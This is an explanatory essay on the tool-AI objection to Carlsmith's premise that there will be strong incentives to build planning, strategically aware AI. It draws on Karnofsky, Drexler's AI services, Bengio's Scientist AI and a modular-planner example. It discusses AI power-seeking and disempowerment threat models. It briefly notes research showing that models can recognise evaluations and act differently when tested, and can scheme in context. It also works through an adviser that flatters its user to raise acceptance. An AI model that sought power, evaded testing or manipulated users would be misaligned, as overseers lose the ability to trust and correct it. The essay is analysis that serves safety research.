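# The tool-AI objection to Carlsmith's premise on incentives for agentic planning

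## What Carlsmith's incentives premise says

The tool-AI objection is a reply to one step in an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently disempower humanity. The argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans and understand how power works. Critics reply that the world can do without such systems, because the valuable work could be done by tools that display an answer and leave people to act on it, or by task-focused services like those Eric Drexler described in 2019 as Comprehensive AI Services. Whether that reply works depends on the argument's premise about the incentives to build planning systems, which is broader than a one-line summary suggests.

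The version at issue comes from Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls it a leading formulation, though he rejects its conclusion. It has six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build "APS systems" (defined below).
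2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, doing damage on the order of $1 trillion or more.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
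6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. The second, the incentives premise, is therefore that if people can build APS systems, they will have strong incentives to do so.

### The three properties

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system can meet this standard without matching humans at every task. Carlsmith deliberately set the standard low, and accepts that some systems that meet it may not be very threatening.

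The objection mainly concerns agentic planning. A system has this property if it pursues objectives by making plans based on models of the world and then executing them. For example, a person might plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. The traveller knows roughly which actions lead to which outcomes, and picks actions whose outcomes rate well by some set of criteria. An AI system counts as an agentic planner if this description fits it well enough to predict what it does, whatever algorithm it runs.

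Carlsmith singles out this kind of cognition because his later premises depend on it. Power helps with almost any goal, but this affects a system's behaviour only if the system chooses actions by considering their consequences. He is somewhat uneasy with the concept, and lists confusion about such abstractions among the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

An agentic planner also has strategic awareness if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world. As a rough test, the models should let the system predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use those models when it plans.

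### What counts as a planner

Carlsmith defines an agentic planner much more loosely than some writing on AI risk, which describes the dangerous agent as a single mind that maximises a utility function, a numerical score over outcomes. His planner need not maximise expected utility or contain an explicit objective function, and its goals can be short-term, complicated and dependent on circumstances. A system that plans only when someone gives it a task still counts, as does one that doesn't modify itself or keep learning after deployment. The planner can consist of many interacting parts, none of which is an agentic planner. It also needs no particular power to act in the world, so a system that can only answer questions may qualify.

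Carlsmith notes that several of these exclusions respond to contrasts that Drexler draws. Because of them, the incentives premise would survive even if a critic showed that nobody will want a single, general, self-improving agent with open-ended goals. An APS system can be bounded, modular and active only occasionally. But the loose definition makes Carlsmith's fourth premise harder to defend, because a planner that works on a short task and then stops has less to gain from power than one with long-range aims. Carlsmith himself counts limited time horizons among the reasons that premise might be false.

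His test cases show where the lines fall.

| System | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it does nothing close to planning with a model of the world | No |
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | Yes | No, its models stop at the Go board |
| MuZero, which learns a model of a game and plans with it | Yes | No, by the same reasoning |
| Self-driving cars as of 2021 | Yes, for some of them | Probably not, their models are too narrow |
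| A language model that merely writes out a business plan | No | No |

The last row matters most for tool AI, meaning AI that works out and displays an answer or a plan but leaves it to people to act. If someone prompts a text predictor like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for an excellent business plan and it produces one, Carlsmith still does not count it as a planner, because it did not select its output in order to promote any objective.

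That verdict is consistent with his remark that a system which only answers questions may qualify, because the difference lies in how the system arrives at its answer. A question-answering system is planning if it compares possible answers by their consequences and gives the one that best serves some objective. This holds even if a person must make a decision before the answer can take effect, so having a human in the loop does not by itself keep a system outside the definition.

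Carlsmith says that agentic planning need not be easy to detect, so observers may also struggle to tell the two kinds of system apart. He leaves it open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, represents the long-term consequences of its moves or only behaves in ways that look strategic. He says much the same of GPT-3-like systems, whose outputs alone do not settle whether something like planning went into them. Impressive behaviour is therefore not enough for a defender of the premise to conclude that a system plans, and a critic cannot call a product a tool just because it looks like one.

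The business-plan example is also dated. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but describes how developers embed them in larger "language agents". The user states an objective, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding system automatically carries out the plan and updates it in response to feedback from the environment. By Carlsmith's definition, the combined system is an agentic planner, whether or not the model itself is one. It may or may not also have the advanced capability and strategic awareness of an APS system.

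### Incentives and flammable tables

Carlsmith assumes that there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. He has to argue that these incentives extend to APS systems in particular, and he uses "incentive" in an unusually wide sense. For example, if people will pay a lot for tables, and the only or cheapest wood available to table-makers is flammable, then in his sense there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a flammable table and buyers would pay as much or more for a fire-resistant one.

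Three routes to APS systems fall under the word:

- **Usefulness:** the tasks people want done require planning and strategic awareness, or go much better with them.
- **Available techniques:** the most efficient way to build a capable system happens to produce an APS system.
- **Byproducts of sophistication:** the properties appear in sufficiently sophisticated systems whether or not the designers aimed for them.

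An objector has to address all three routes. Evidence that customers would be content with a tool bears only on usefulness. A company could intend to build a tool and still end up with an APS system by either of the other two routes.

The byproducts route stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive" a long way, because no one has to want an APS system or even know that they have made one. The premise is closer to a forecast that the pressures on developers will push them towards APS systems, by one path or another, than to a forecast about demand. This broad usage makes the premise easier to satisfy than its wording suggests. The usage is still legitimate, because the later premises depend on APS systems existing, whether or not anyone asked for them.

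### The 80% and the standard for the objection

Carlsmith gives the incentives premise a credence of 80%, assuming that APS systems are feasible. Most of that credence comes from usefulness, since he expects planning and strategic awareness to be necessary or very helpful for a variety of tasks. The other two routes raise his credence somewhat.

The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that the combination is not so useful, even for tasks that seem to require it. Carlsmith is wary of his own intuition that a given task obviously needs a given ability. He suggests the premise could turn out false if collections of modular or highly specialised systems can do these tasks without together amounting to an APS system, or if neural networks can do them without being planners, or strategically aware, in the sense that helps predict their behaviour.

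Carlsmith also expects non-APS systems to play a key role in the economy whether or not the premise is true. If it is false, he says, they are "basically the only game in town". A flourishing market in AI tools is therefore not evidence against the premise on its own, because he predicts that market either way. A critic has to argue that tools and services will leave almost no room for APS systems.

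That standard is demanding, and it leaves some cases unclear. If tools did nine-tenths of the valuable work while a few armies and trading firms had strong reasons to field APS systems, the premise would seem to hold, because tools would not be the only systems worth building. Yet Carlsmith introduces the question by asking about strong incentives "especially on a widespread scale", and a few buyers are hardly widespread. He does not settle such cases, and concedes that his premises are too imprecise for the kind of forecasting that prediction markets do. A critic who established only that tools would do nine-tenths of the work would not have refuted him, but would have shown that there would be fewer APS systems in fewer hands, which should matter to the later steps of the argument about deployment and loss of control.

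### What the number does to the total

Carlsmith's credences for the other five premises are 65% that APS systems become feasible, 40% that safe ones are much harder to build, 65% that some seek power with high-impact results, 40% that this scales to the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe. Each is conditional on the premises before it. Multiplied together, the five give

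0.65 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.064,

or about 6.4%. The incentives premise scales that figure directly:

| Credence in the incentives premise | Total risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| 80% (Carlsmith) | 5.1% |
| 50% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.3% |

The first row shows Carlsmith's reported estimate of roughly 5%. If a critic persuaded Carlsmith to lower his probability for the incentives premise from 80% to 20%, the estimated risk of permanent disempowerment would fall by three-quarters but would still be more than 1%.

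Even a complete refutation of the incentives premise would not bring the risk to zero, because the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound. Catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false, and two of Carlsmith's examples bear directly on the tool-AI objection. People might build dangerous APS systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity, and systems that fall short of the APS definition might still seek power. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not strictly fit the premises.

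In an appendix to the report, Carlsmith restates the argument in three premises and drops the one about incentives. He lowers his credence that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones from 40% to 35%, because without strong incentives a flawed system is less likely to look worth deploying. If 40% is right when the incentives premise is true, and that premise has an 80% chance of being true, then the 35% average implies about 15% when it is false (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35). Carlsmith does not make this calculation himself, and the inputs are too rough to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits the view that weak incentives would make the danger considerably smaller without removing it.

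Carlsmith calls his estimates highly unstable and says that his central figure moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations are salient to him. When he uses low-end and high-end credences throughout the argument, the total ranges from about 1% to about 40%. The 1% to 10% range is wider than the drop that would result from lowering the incentives premise from 80% to 20%. The table is therefore more useful for showing how the premise enters the argument than for estimating the size of the risk.

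In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%, without saying which credences had changed. Greater confidence in the incentives premise cannot explain the increase by itself, because even at 100% for that premise, his original credences in the other five give a product of only 6.4%. Unless the new total comes largely from scenarios outside the six premises, the product of the other five must have risen by more than half.

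A shorter version of the report has since appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. It does not change the premise in substance. Thorstad's list of premises, taken from the 2025 text, gives the second as "There will be strong incentives to do so", the same words as in the abstract of the 2021 report. Carlsmith quotes from the new version's conclusion in a post announcing it, *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He still expects strong incentives, "among many actors, of widely varying levels of social responsibility", and still puts the overall risk above 10%. The quoted passage gives no probability for the incentives premise. The 80% estimate dates from April 2021, when he used GPT-3 as his example of a language model.

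## The argument that tools and AI services are enough

### Karnofsky's tools and agents

The case for tools instead of agents goes back to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

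Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky set out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions also score well, whereas an agent carries out the action.

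If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose what the program does with the result. Karnofsky believed the calculation could be separated this way in most or all modern software, and concluded that a tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI will work. He expected such a tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent. Google Maps ranks routes by what would happen if someone drove them. It doesn't rank possible displays by their effect on the driver, so its ranking doesn't favor misleading maps. For the same reason, it seems to fall outside Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning.

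Karnofsky answered two common objections to his argument. The first was that a general AI would have to improve itself and would become an agent in the process. He suggested running a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool. The second was that a tool would need to go out and gather data. He replied that the tool could treat its data as fixed and report what else would be useful to collect, and why.

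The institute's response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, relabelled his proposal "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". An oracle is an AI that answers questions. Karnofsky had tried to distinguish his tools from oracles, which in the discussions he had seen were agents with their own goals that their makers had confined.

Karnofsky's argument depends on programmers being able to find the scoring step and decide what follows it. This is easy in a route planner but harder in a large neural network, which developers train rather than write line by line. He accepted that some paths to general AI might rule out a tool mode, but thought that most of those paths would also rule out the institute's plan to design safe goals. Where the scoring step can be separated from what follows it, the owner of a good tool can turn it into an agent by changing what follows.

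### Three claims about tools

People who say that tools are enough may mean any of three things:

- **Ability:** tools can do the valuable work.
- **Prediction:** developers and buyers will prefer tools.
- **Recommendation:** developers and buyers ought to prefer tools.

Only the prediction contradicts the incentives premise. Even if tools could do all the work, the premise could still be true, because agents might do it faster or more cheaply, just as email is faster than the post though the post can carry nearly any of the same messages. The recommendation is also compatible with the premise, and is most needed if the premise is true, because there is little point in urging people to avoid building something they don't want to build. The prediction also has to cover planners that nobody set out to build, because Carlsmith's premise includes them.

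Karnofsky made all three claims, but he extrapolated his prediction from the software of 2012. When people told him that teams would build agents to gain power quickly and outrace their rivals, he did not dispute this. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the right response was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. That may be good advice, but it does not reduce the incentive to build agents.

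### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) defends the prediction much more fully in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler was arguing against the idea that AI progress must culminate in what he called an AGI (artificial general intelligence) agent, a single, general system that improves itself and pursues open-ended goals in the world. Other writers had given two reasons to expect one: self-improving AI might turn into an AGI agent almost unavoidably, or AGI agents might be so valuable that people could hardly resist building them.

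His alternative was Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general capability comes from many AI services, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. What matters to them is the quality, reliability and cost of the service.
2. No single service needs every ability. But people will keep asking for new services, so someone or something must be able to keep adding new abilities.
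3. Developing a service is itself a set of tasks: defining what it should do, designing and building it, testing it, deploying it, collecting feedback and upgrading it. AI can take over these tasks one at a time.
4. As it does, the range of services grows to include the service of developing new ones. Services can then become comprehensive, and AI can speed up its own development, without any system rewriting itself and without a general agent in charge.
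5. An AGI agent would therefore add nothing useful that the services could not provide, and it would be harder and riskier to build. In Drexler's words, AGI agents "offer no compelling value".

Drexler expected scientific curiosity and long-standing ambitions to draw some people towards AGI agents anyway. But he thought the stronger forces of military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare did not in themselves require such agents. He also saw practical advantages in services. Developers can test components separately, compare independent proposals and use some systems to check the work of others for faults. These checks are harder to apply to a single opaque agent, which might also have reasons to deceive its testers.

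In response to the worry that heavy optimisation produces agents by accident, he argued that optimising a component for a bounded task removes any modelling and search the task doesn't need, so optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument applies only to planning that is useless to the task, since the same pressure would favour planning that helps.

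The last step of the argument is also partly a matter of definition. Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. Anything useful that an AGI agent could do therefore counts as a possible service, and his catalogue of services includes agents. He rejects packing everything into one self-modifying system. That is a good reply to someone who thinks only a unified mind could be generally intelligent, but it gives little basis for estimating how many of the services will themselves be planners.

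### Curing cancer without an agent

Drexler uses biomedical research as a case study. The example comes from an earlier paper on AI goals, in which a superintelligent system is given the task of curing cancer. The system might steal resources, cover the planet in robotic laboratories or kidnap people for experiments unless its instructions ruled these out.

Drexler replies that nobody would organise the work that way. Developing even one new treatment takes many kinds of expertise, from modelling biological systems to running experiments and analysing the data. Other people allocate money, manage projects and review competing proposals, while doctors, patients, regulators and legislatures have a say in what happens next. He expects different AI systems to automate the technical and managerial tasks piece by piece. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of cancer research as one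 task for a generic system to learn.

People would stay in charge of funding, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, as law and ethics usually require. One AI system might help them by describing a research plan's likely effects on people, and another might predict which parts of the plan people would object to, so that reviewers can spend their limited time on those. No one would have to write a complete definition of human welfare for a machine.

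Drexler's example strongly supports the claim that services could do the work. It also gives a reason to expect people to use them, since a research institute would gain little by replacing this arrangement with one agent. But medicine is a favourable case for Drexler because outside oversight is already part of the job, whereas a hedge fund or a hacking group doesn't need an ethics board's approval. Some of the services in his example may also be planners themselves. An automated project manager that compares possible research programmes by their expected results, picks one and assigns the work would fit Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning, even with a tight budget and deadline.

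### What Drexler grants

Drexler acknowledges limits to his argument. He accepts that AI services will produce some bounded agents, and that anyone with access to advanced services could use them to build the dangerous kind of agent. Interacting services might also develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody planned, and he sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. Because so many people want to realise the dream of AGI, he thinks it likely that "AGI will, in fact, be realized unless actively prevented". He hopes it would arrive in a world that already had superintelligent services to help with security and control.

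By 2023, with GPT-4 available, he thought his general picture had held up well, because people were using language models for focused services such as translation and writing code. In 2019 he had also argued that fitting every ability into one system would be more complicated than spreading them across many. But language models showed that one system could have a very wide range of abilities, and he accepted that this weakened his argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents now seemed easier to develop than he had thought, and he considered their development likely, even though services had made them less valuable. He also said that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably.

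Drexler holds only part of the objection attributed to him. He thinks that services can do the work and that people ought to prefer them. He also thinks that the practical incentives to build AGI agents are "surprisingly weak". This prediction is about incentives, as Carlsmith's premise is, but it covers a narrower class of systems. He doesn't predict that AGI agents will stay unbuilt, and his view resembles Carlsmith's scenario in which people build dangerous systems out of curiosity.

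Carlsmith addresses Drexler's chapter on AGI agents in a footnote, saying that many of its arguments concern self-improving or "unbounded" agents, which are not his focus. This is a fair reading of the chapter. Suppose a defence ministry wants an AI system to plan and run its response to a week-long cyberattack and then shut down. Drexler could count that as a bounded service, and his list of things people want from AI includes "disarming an opponent". Carlsmith would still count the system as an APS system if it outperformed the best human strategists and planned with a good model of who would gain control of what.

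Other parts of Drexler's report come closer to denying the incentives premise. He claims, for example, that a set of services need not form an agent, that a system with broad knowledge can still have a narrow task, and that people have little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

### Who would want an agent anyway

Critics of "no compelling value" argue that an agent's value depends on who is judging it. Drexler compares a world that has every service with the same world plus an AGI agent, and finds little difference. A company or an army instead compares itself with its rivals. It might build an agent because the agent would be ready sooner, or would act without waiting for approval, even if society as a whole gained nothing. Someone else may want a machine that earns money unsupervised. Drexler himself says that people building "money-maximizers" with open-ended goals would present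 particularly difficult problems.

Defenders of the tool-AI objection have a reasonable answer about financial incentives. A careful investor would not want a machine that chooses its own strategy for making money, because it is hard to tell a strategy that fails gracefully from one that ends like Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, or Bernie Madoff's fraud. In high-frequency trading, where people are too slow to approve each trade, they can still make the strategic decisions with AI help before deployment. The deployed system then only has to react to patterns in numbers. It needs no picture of the wider world, so it would lack strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense. The answer is weaker for investors who aren't careful, and Madoff's many clients suggest that such investors are common.

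Other comparisons are less encouraging for Drexler. In chess, teams of a human and a computer did well for about a decade, until the human became mostly a liability. Businesses face a similar pressure. The owner of a pizza company with a few hundred staff can dictate the recipe and most of the policy, but an owner with thousands of staff has to delegate. Someone who invests in many companies mostly rewards the ones that promise the highest profits. Supervision takes time at every stage, so the people in charge have a reason to give it up.

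For these reasons, even people sympathetic to Drexler may see services as a stage before agents. One such forecast, which assumes fairly responsible developers, has human-level services arriving months to a decade before human-level AI with broad goals of its own. That delay could be very useful for safety work, but it would do little to weaken the incentives premise, because the premise covers the whole period to 2070.

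### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent proposal for non-agentic AI is the "Scientist AI" described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is designed to understand the world without acting to change it. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system has no lasting goals and keeps no memory from one question to the next.

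A Scientist AI goes further than Karnofsky's tool, which still searches for the action that maximises some parameter. It outputs probabilities, and for any consistent question its world model and data determine one correct probability. The design is meant to leave the system no freedom to choose answers based on their effects.

The 2025 paper describes a cycle for doing scientific experiments without an AI agent. The system assigns probabilities to several theories and proposes experiments, favouring those with a high expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. For two equally likely theories, the expected gain is zero if both predict the same result, and one bit, enough to settle the question, if they predict opposite results with certainty. People then carry out or simulate the experiment, and the new data start the next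 round.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI can do scientific research, and that researchers, developers and policymakers ought to favour it. But they agree with Carlsmith's premise on incentives. They say that many human tasks require agency, and that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for AI that is "more agentic and autonomous". They see global coordination as the only way to stop this, and do not predict that developers will prefer non-agentic AI. One of their three main uses for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action when the probability of harm is too high, which assumes that there will be agents.

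Their later work bears on Carlsmith's byproducts route, since it aims to stop a system meant only to predict from starting to plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a training process that never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. It also records most text as "someone claimed X" rather than as "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human goals instead of imitating them. They then prove, under stated assumptions, that

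probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. As a made-up example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and the researchers argue that they are but do not prove it. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

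If they are right, a developer who wants a pure predictor can probably get one. But the guarantee covers only the predictor, and the 2025 paper explains how someone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, feeding the results back in and asking again. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit where Bengio leads this research, says that LawZero is now working on agentic extensions of the predictor.

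## Carlsmith's reply, and whether a set of tools can itself be an agent

Carlsmith concedes much of the case for tools. Translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting how people will respond don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at 2021 performance levels. He allows that most of the work of automating advanced capabilities might be like this. Specialised systems have advantages in many settings, such as factories, and may need to plan less. The AI of 2021 mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. That partly reflected what people knew how to build, but he thinks it may also suggest which systems will matter economically. Developers might also avoid building systems that plan because such systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern.

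People often predict that an AI system will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use that ability to do it. Carlsmith concedes that such predictions seem to him to have a poor record. Writing complex code, for example, seemed to require high-level planning, yet in 2021 it was unclear whether the programs that wrote such code planned at all. This record counts against his own main argument, which starts from what tasks seem to require.

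### Why he still expects planners

That main argument is that planning is useful, because it is a general way to get results in complicated, unfamiliar settings that leave little room for trial and error. Selling a new product, running an experiment and pursuing a military goal all take place in such settings, as do many of the smaller tasks within them, such as gathering information and allocating money. Strategic awareness helps because these tasks involve other people with their own aims. Carlsmith would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for such work.

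Carlsmith argues that even a system that only predicts events might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. That is a problem for Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, because the planning would happen before the system displayed anything. But a forecaster that plans how to use its computing time is not yet an APS system. To be one, it would also have to plan using a model of power over people, which a weather forecaster would not need.

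For the available-techniques route, Carlsmith argues that many useful tasks, such as designing a good railway system, come with too little data to train a separate system for each. The most efficient way to automate them might therefore be to train planners with a broad picture of the world and then adapt them to particular jobs. For the byproducts route, his example is a text predictor that starts to plan internally.

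### General training and narrow tasks

Drexler expected optimisation to keep systems narrow, so that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) doubted this because people reuse most of the same mental faculties from one task to the next. He argued that if many services need similar faculties, it will probably be more efficient to combine those services in one system, especially one that can learn new tasks without retraining.

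Ngo was right about breadth. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are general models. Companies train them on enormous amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring outputs. Drexler's own report described an early sign of this. Google had trained a single network to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. The network had no more parameters than the single-pair version, and its results were reasonably close to those of the best single-pair systems.

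Specialised AI services still exist, but they are mostly built on general models. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that the most advanced models cost too much for most jobs, which creates demand for cheaper ones tuned to a purpose. It also points out that many agents may be copies of a single base model. Such a market looks like Drexler's from the outside, but each service may have far more knowledge than its job requires.

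That only partly supports the techniques route. The efficient way to build capable systems did turn out to give them broad knowledge of people, institutions and computers, but a system can have such knowledge without planning. Drexler devotes chapter 21 to this difference, using translation as an example. A perfect translator would need to understand human motives, cultural references, sport and technical subjects, so developers have good reason to keep adding knowledge. Its task would still be only to turn text in one language into text in another. Developers don't have to specify formal limits, because the training data and scoring already imply them. Drexler leaves open how many tasks resemble translation, and he makes an exception for autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraint, where similar knowledge could bring enormous risks.

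Carlsmith can accept all of this, since a system has strategic awareness in his sense only if it uses its knowledge of power when it plans. But training gave Drexler's translator its narrow task, whereas users choose a general model's task. A user can have the same model translate contracts and then ask it how to win a takeover fight. Such a model is narrow only in how people use it and what software they connect it to, which is a weaker barrier than Drexler had in mind.

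Researchers have also begun to measure what models know about their own situation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues whose title states its finding: *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this ability. Customers have no obvious reason to pay for a model that can spot a test, so the ability looks like a byproduct. It is also strategically relevant, because a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave differently at other times.

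Models are weaker at other kinds of self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) compared 18 models with three groups of people on 15 cognitive functions. The models tended to do worse than people on self-awareness and metacognition (roughly, the ability to judge one's own thinking). Some of these functions did not improve in step with overall awareness.

A model can also recognise a test without using that knowledge to plan anything. *Frontier models are capable of in-context scheming*, a 2024 paper by Meinke and colleagues, bears more directly on planning, but going by its title, it reports that models can scheme, which doesn't show that they usually do. The evidence that such traits arise as byproducts is therefore stronger for knowledge than for planning. Whether planning arises this way is a less pressing question because developers already build planners on purpose, for example by putting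 a language model inside a language agent.

### The modular chief executive

Carlsmith's most direct answer to the services model is that the parts of a planner need not plan. Suppose a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning, and connects four systems:

1. A generator proposes plans.
2. An earnings predictor estimates what each plan would do to the company's long-term earnings.
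3. An approval predictor estimates whether a panel of human judges would call the plan legal and ethical.
4. A task splitter breaks the chosen plan into jobs and assigns them to further systems.

With made-up figures, one round might look like this:

| Plan | Predicted earnings | Would the judges approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a product defect | $90 million | No |
| Buy a smaller rival | $70 million | Yes |
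| Raise prices | $40 million | Yes |

The software discards the cover-up and picks the purchase, which has the higher predicted earnings of the two plans left. The task splitter then assigns the work of valuing the rival, drafting an offer and arranging a loan. No single part is trying to make the company rich by acceptable means. The earnings predictor, for example, would assess a terrible plan just as readily as a good one. Yet the best way to predict the company's next move is to assume that it will choose the most profitable plan the judges would accept, and a system that fits this description is an agentic planner by Carlsmith's definition. The whole system also has strategic awareness if the earnings predictor can predict how rivals, lenders and regulators would respond as the company gained power. The engineers intended to build a planner and used modules to do it.

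In chapter 6, Drexler denies that a system of services naturally amounts to a single agent, understood as a utility maximiser. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score. A group of such agents need not act as if it were maximising any such score. In a standard example, three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one, and no assignment of scores to the plans can match those preferences. Drexler adds that services can compete with and criticise one another, and that a client can choose between competing services, which is impossible with a single agent.

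All of that is correct, but Carlsmith's planner doesn't have to maximise a utility function. A company with quarrelling directors can still plan a takeover. The modular chief executive is more orderly than the three voters, because its rule for choosing plans ranks them consistently. A client can play services off against each other only while they remain separate, so the company loses that freedom once it has connected the four systems and left them running. Drexler accepts that combinations of services could carry out complex agent behaviour, up to that of a unitary AGI system.

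Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler as a precedent for their view that general intelligence may first appear in a network of limited agents. They also suggest that such a group could have beliefs and goals that differ from those of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests the same about fully automated corporations. Both papers draw on a philosophical theory of group agency, not on experiments. In Tomašev and colleagues' worked example, one agent coordinates a financial report while others find company filings, extract the figures and analyse trends. The group does something that no member could do alone, but it could do this without having a goal of its own.

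Ngo doubted that cleanly separated modules would stay competitive, because many complex tasks don't divide that way. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. He expected modules whose roles people specify, or even understand, to be less competitive than modules that training shapes freely. Calling the freely trained modules "services" would mean little, since each lobe of the human brain would then be a service too.

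Ngo also argued that something has to combine the modules for each new job. This overseer would need broad knowledge of the world and a long time to carry out and monitor its plans, so it would be hard to keep bounded. Drexler could reply that the overseer would consist of bounded services, and the dispute would then be about how well such an arrangement would compete. Carlsmith's premise survives either way. But if Ngo is right, the safety case for modularity is weaker, because people can inspect four parts with known jobs much more easily than a network that has developed its own division of labour.

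### When a person chooses

Modules also allow a person to do one of the jobs. Suppose the company keeps its human chief executive, who reads the proposed plans and picks one. If she understands them, sometimes rejects them all and can ask for others, her objective guides the choice. Carlsmith classes agents made up centrally of people, such as corporations and nations, as human. The company would still be planning, but no AI system in it would have to be a planner, so the tool-AI objection holds in such cases.

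Carlsmith notes that a person's part in a system may make no difference if it doesn't meaningfully constrain what the whole system does. An executive who always approves the top plan adds only a delay. Even a careful executive can choose only among the plans she is shown. If a generator considers 10,000 plans and shows her three, it has already made most of the choice. Tomašev and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, in which a network of agents sets the objectives and hires people for narrow tasks. They would still count that network as a general AI, in a weaker sense.

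The way developers train the adviser matters as well. Drexler distinguishes advice optimised to produce a result from advice optimised to produce a result *if the client follows it*. Suppose frank advice would earn $100 million but has a 30% chance of acceptance, while flattering advice would earn $60 million and has a 90% chance. An adviser that maximises expected results compares

0.3 × 100 = 30 with 0.9 × 60 = 54,

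and flatters. It also gains from any trick that makes acceptance likelier. An adviser that maximises results given acceptance compares 100 with 60 and is frank, and manipulation gains it nothing. So a planning tool can give excellent advice without having any reason to manipulate its user. Drexler warned, however, that competition may favour the adviser that customers find more appealing. Carlsmith and Ngo both expect pressure to remove the human chooser altogether once she slows the system down.

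### The price of a broad definition

Carlsmith defines planners loosely enough to include the modular chief executive, but this also weakens his later claim that planners with flawed goals will tend to seek power. He admits that the claim may fail for weak enough versions of his concepts, and that someone making the argument could slide between weak and strong versions.

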